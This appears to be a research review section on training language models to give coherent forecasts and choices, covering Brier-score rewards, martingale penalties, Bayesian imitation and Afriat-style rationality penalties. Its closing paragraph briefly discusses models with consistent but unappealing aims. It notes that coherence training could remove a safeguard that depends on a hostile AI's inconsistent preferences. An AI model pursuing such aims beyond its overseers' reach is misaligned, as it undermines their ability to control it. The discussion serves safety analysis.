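#### Training on forecasts alone

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model for accuracy and measured its coherence afterwards. They used other language models to write about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, answered each question and gave a probability q that its answer was right. Its reward included a Brier-style score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer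 and −q² for a wrong one.

If a model gives an answer with confidence q, and the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the score is proper, and the maximum is p². For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, the maximum is 0.0025, barely more than the zero the model gets for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

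Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every right answer. The extra point does not depend on q, so the best probability to report stays the same, but the 5% guess now has an expected score of 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. A proper score can make honest reports optimal and still give a model little incentive to answer informatively.

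They then ran the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues on questions about events up to 2028. For some of the checks, the table shows the average violation, measured by the guaranteed gain in log score.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
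| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Violations fell on nine of the ten coherence checks, even though the reward did not compare answers with one another. The main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, but the detailed results support only 15%. Training on outcomes can thus make forecasts somewhat more coherent as a by-product.

The exception is negation, the simplest relation. Most of the training questions were open-ended, and a question such as "Who will become prime minister?" has no negation that the reward could score. This may be why the model did not learn to make the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, though it doesn't explain why the model got worse at this.

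### Agreement with later answers

Kim and colleagues trained models to satisfy the martingale property by penalising the early drift they had found in repeated answers to the same question. The penalty trains the model to begin with the answers it would otherwise drift towards.

The training program has the model generate several sequences of answers to one question. It averages the model's predictions for a later answer, such as the sixth, and uses this average as a fixed target for an earlier prediction, such as the second. Training doesn't need correct answers because the target comes from the model's own predictions.

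The method greatly reduced drift in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including on question sets not used in training. When the prompt included five of Llama's own earlier answers, its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its accuracy when asked directly.

Calibration did not improve consistently. With the same five answers in the prompt, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell on two sets of questions, from 0.197 to 0.067 and from 0.126 to 0.085, but rose on a third, from 0.128 to 0.157. Kim and colleagues point out that the method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

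The penalty also covers only one kind of coherence. A model could give rain a 70% chance every time it is asked about rain, and dry weather a 60% chance every time it is asked about dry weather. Its answer to each question stays the same, so the penalty is zero, but the two probabilities add up to 130%.

#### Learning from a Bayesian model

Developers can also train a model to imitate coherent answers. According to Andrews, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, then trained them on the predictions of a separate Bayesian model. The language models then performed much better, including on new tasks.

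This is ordinary supervised training, with no penalty for contradictions. It requires a Bayesian model whose assumptions suit the task, which is easy to build when the possible causes and their probabilities are known, but much harder for a question about next year's election. Betz and Richardson similarly trained networks on text that spelled out the consequences of the networks' own beliefs, but here the coherent text comes from another model.

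### Penalties for beliefs and choices

Andrews proposes a more general approach but has not run training experiments. A developer would generate artificial problems, record the model's answers, and penalise the model according to how far those answers are from rational. He describes three penalties.

For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit, calculated over all the events at once. For purchases, it is one minus the efficiency index from the test based on Afriat's theorem. The index can miss a violation when a rejected basket costs the same as the chosen one. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if prices are drawn randomly and the model always spends its whole budget.

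The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. Suppose rain tickets cost twice as much as dry ones, and the model still buys more of them. For a buyer who values each extra dollar no more than the last, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. If the model is then offered both tickets for the same day at equal prices and buys more dry ones, it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. No single credence explains both choices, even though they can pass the test for ordinary purchases. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition for a set of such choices to fit one set of beliefs and one utility function.

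Once a model satisfies the condition, no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction, as with de Finetti's and Afriat's theorems. This guarantee covers only the questions asked, so reducing the penalty to zero on artificial problems about weather tickets would not guarantee coherent answers about house prices.

Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that different answers to the same problem also count as violations. A second model would look for problems that expose contradictions, and the model being trained would keep to one role within each set of problems.

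He presents these penalties as examples of a broader programme by Pres and colleagues (2026). They argue that many things people want from language models require consistent answers to related inputs, and that developers should train for this consistency directly. Developers could impose it as a strict constraint or as a penalty balanced against other training aims. They can use the theorems to decide which requirements to impose. Without the theorems, a developer might reward something weaker, such as agreement between repeated answers to one question, which a model can achieve even if its answers to different questions contradict each other.

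### Which beliefs and which goals

Andrews acknowledges the main limit of his proposal, which is that coherence does not determine which beliefs or goals a model has. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by 150% would incur no penalty. Dragonevskiy makes the same point with a consistent believer in a flat earth, from whom a bettor who can exploit only logical contradictions cannot profit. Knowledge has to come from another part of training, such as Dragonevskiy's Brier term, and his collapsed runs show what can happen without it.

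Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, are more optimistic, but they mean something different by coherence. They look for the set of answers to many questions to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. They argue that several methods for improving models without outside feedback, including debates between copies of a model, work by finding such sets of answers, and that these methods have matched training on correct labels.

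The limit still applies, because the information comes from the pretrained model and not from consistency alone. The method picks the consistent set of answers that best fits what the model learned from text. If that text repeats a consistent falsehood, the chosen answers may repeat it too.

The same problem arises with goals. Andrews notes that Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences but sometimes have unappealing aims. Penalizing inconsistent choices would leave those aims in place and could make a model pursue them more reliably. It would also remove the safeguard Goldstein suggested, which is to drain a hostile system's resources through losing trades, because that works only while the system's preferences are inconsistent.
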